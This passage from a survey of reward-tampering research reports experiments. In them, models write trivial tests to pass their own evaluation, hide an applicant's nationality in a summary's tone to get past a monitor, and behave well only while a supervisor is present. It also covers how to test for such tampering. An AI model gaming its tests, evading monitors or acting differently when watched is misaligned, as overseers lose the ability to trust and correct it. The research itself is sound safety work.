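*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) was an early investigation of reward tampering in language models, and Farquhar and colleagues cite it as a demonstration of the problem. In later experiments, Wu and Tang's models learned to rewrite their tests, and Africa and Ting's models graded themselves.

Farquhar and colleagues also gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, partial control over its own evaluation. The model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A separate model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for passing the tests counted ten times as much as the reward for writing them. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the later reward for passing, so it favours tests that are easy to pass. MONA instead trains each step only on its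 own reward.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model had stopped writing real tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the input unchanged. It earned a higher observed reward than the MONA model but did worse on good tests that neither model saw. The researchers had told both models to act as bad programmers, because Gemini otherwise solved these problems too well to leave room for improvement. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to the exploit, and the model learned nothing new from MONA.

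Their loan experiment, in which a model hid an applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, shows how to measure corruption that nobody can see. The experiment was designed so that an honest reviewer could be right at most 70% of the time. With +1 for each correct decision and −1 for each wrong one, the highest average score such a reviewer could expect was 0.4. A higher score therefore suggested that nationality was influencing the decisions. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, and the ordinary model's decisions changed with it.

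A second model monitored the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality. In one run the team accidentally reversed the sign of this penalty, so it rewarded mentions instead. The ordinary model behaved much as before, leaving nationality out and conveying it through tone. The researchers think it already tended to omit nationality before training. The monitor's clean reports therefore don't seem to show that the penalty taught the model to hide.

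In all these tests, the model changes something that feeds into its reward. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model can distort its training even when every rating is honest. In RLHF, people usually compare answers the model itself wrote. If the better answers also share some irrelevant feature, raters will prefer them for their quality, but the reward model may learn to reward the feature.

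To test this, the researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce a mix of good answers that mentioned "AI" and poor answers that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. In 41% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in 0.12%. When people labelled a sample, the figures were similar, at 36% and 1.3%. When two answers were otherwise alike, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with "AI" 77% of the time.

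Training on these preferences raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%. Picking the best of 16 answers without further training raised it from 20% to 60%. Picking the best of several answers also amplified nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexism and concern for self-preservation. When the researchers made biased and unbiased answers equally good, the amplification disappeared. Existing remedies either failed or made the answers worse.

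The researchers deliberately built the link between quality and bias into the model, so the experiment shows what RLHF does with such a link, not how often one arises. The experiment also extends the idea of a corrupted channel. Each comparison is correct for the answers compared, but error enters because the model determined which answers the raters saw. Decoupling would not obviously help, since the same model would still produce the answers sent for rating.

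*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the 2017 gridworlds to language models as text. The prompts contain the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions, but don't mention the goal, the rewards or safety. These omissions are partly a precaution, since the environments have been public for years and descriptions of them may be in a model's training data. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* also avoids mentioning safety. It adds five realistic counterparts to the gridworlds, including a database migration, a deployment pipeline and a compliance review, in which a model has to learn from experience which actions are dangerous.

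### What a pass or a failure shows

Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test". They advise extreme caution about using a design in the real world if it tampers in REALab, but a design that doesn't tamper there may still do so elsewhere. REALab's agents can move a block in only a limited number of ways, whereas an assistant can influence its user in countless ways. REALab's agents can also do their tasks without noticing the registers, but an assistant has to learn what affects its user to be useful.

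Failing a simulated test can be much stronger evidence about a design than passing one. Suppose half of all designs would tamper in real use, and the simulation catches 40% of these and wrongly fails 5% of the others. A failure then raises the probability that a design would tamper from 50% to 89%, while a pass lowers it only to 39%. Leike and colleagues make the same point about their gridworlds, and recommend combining tests with formal verification and with methods for inspecting what a network has learned.

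An agent may also pass because it never discovered that it could tamper. In several REALab experiments, agents explored too little to find this out when the registers were too far from the apples, and the researchers had to adjust the distance. A pass at a large distance therefore mostly reflects the environment's layout. A good remedy is the check that Farquhar and colleagues ran on MONA, which starts the agent with the exploit already learned and tests whether training removes it.

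A large number of episodes can make a result seem more certain than it is. If an agent never tampers in 5,000 episodes, its tampering rate is very probably below 0.06%, but this bound applies only to that trained agent in that environment. Even if three quarters of all training runs produced agents that tamper, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that neither agent from two runs did.

An agent can fail a tampering test without having had a reason to tamper, because random exploration or the simulated physics can corrupt its feedback, as happened to the secure baseline in 6% of episodes. Corruption can also be harmless if it affects only feedback that is irrelevant to the task. Results also depend on the threshold for counting corruption. With a threshold of 10, an agent that added 9 to every reading, the value of nine small apples, would have passed. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend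 comparing both a design's corruption and its true return with those of a baseline.

A measure of tampering becomes less reliable once it is part of the training signal. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind. Testers should therefore keep at least one measure of tampering out of the agent's training.

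The most capable agents are also harder to test because they may recognise a test. Leike and colleagues give the example of diesel cars that ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions check. Their absent-supervisor task reproduces this problem on a small scale, and both algorithms they trained learned to behave well only while the supervisor was present.
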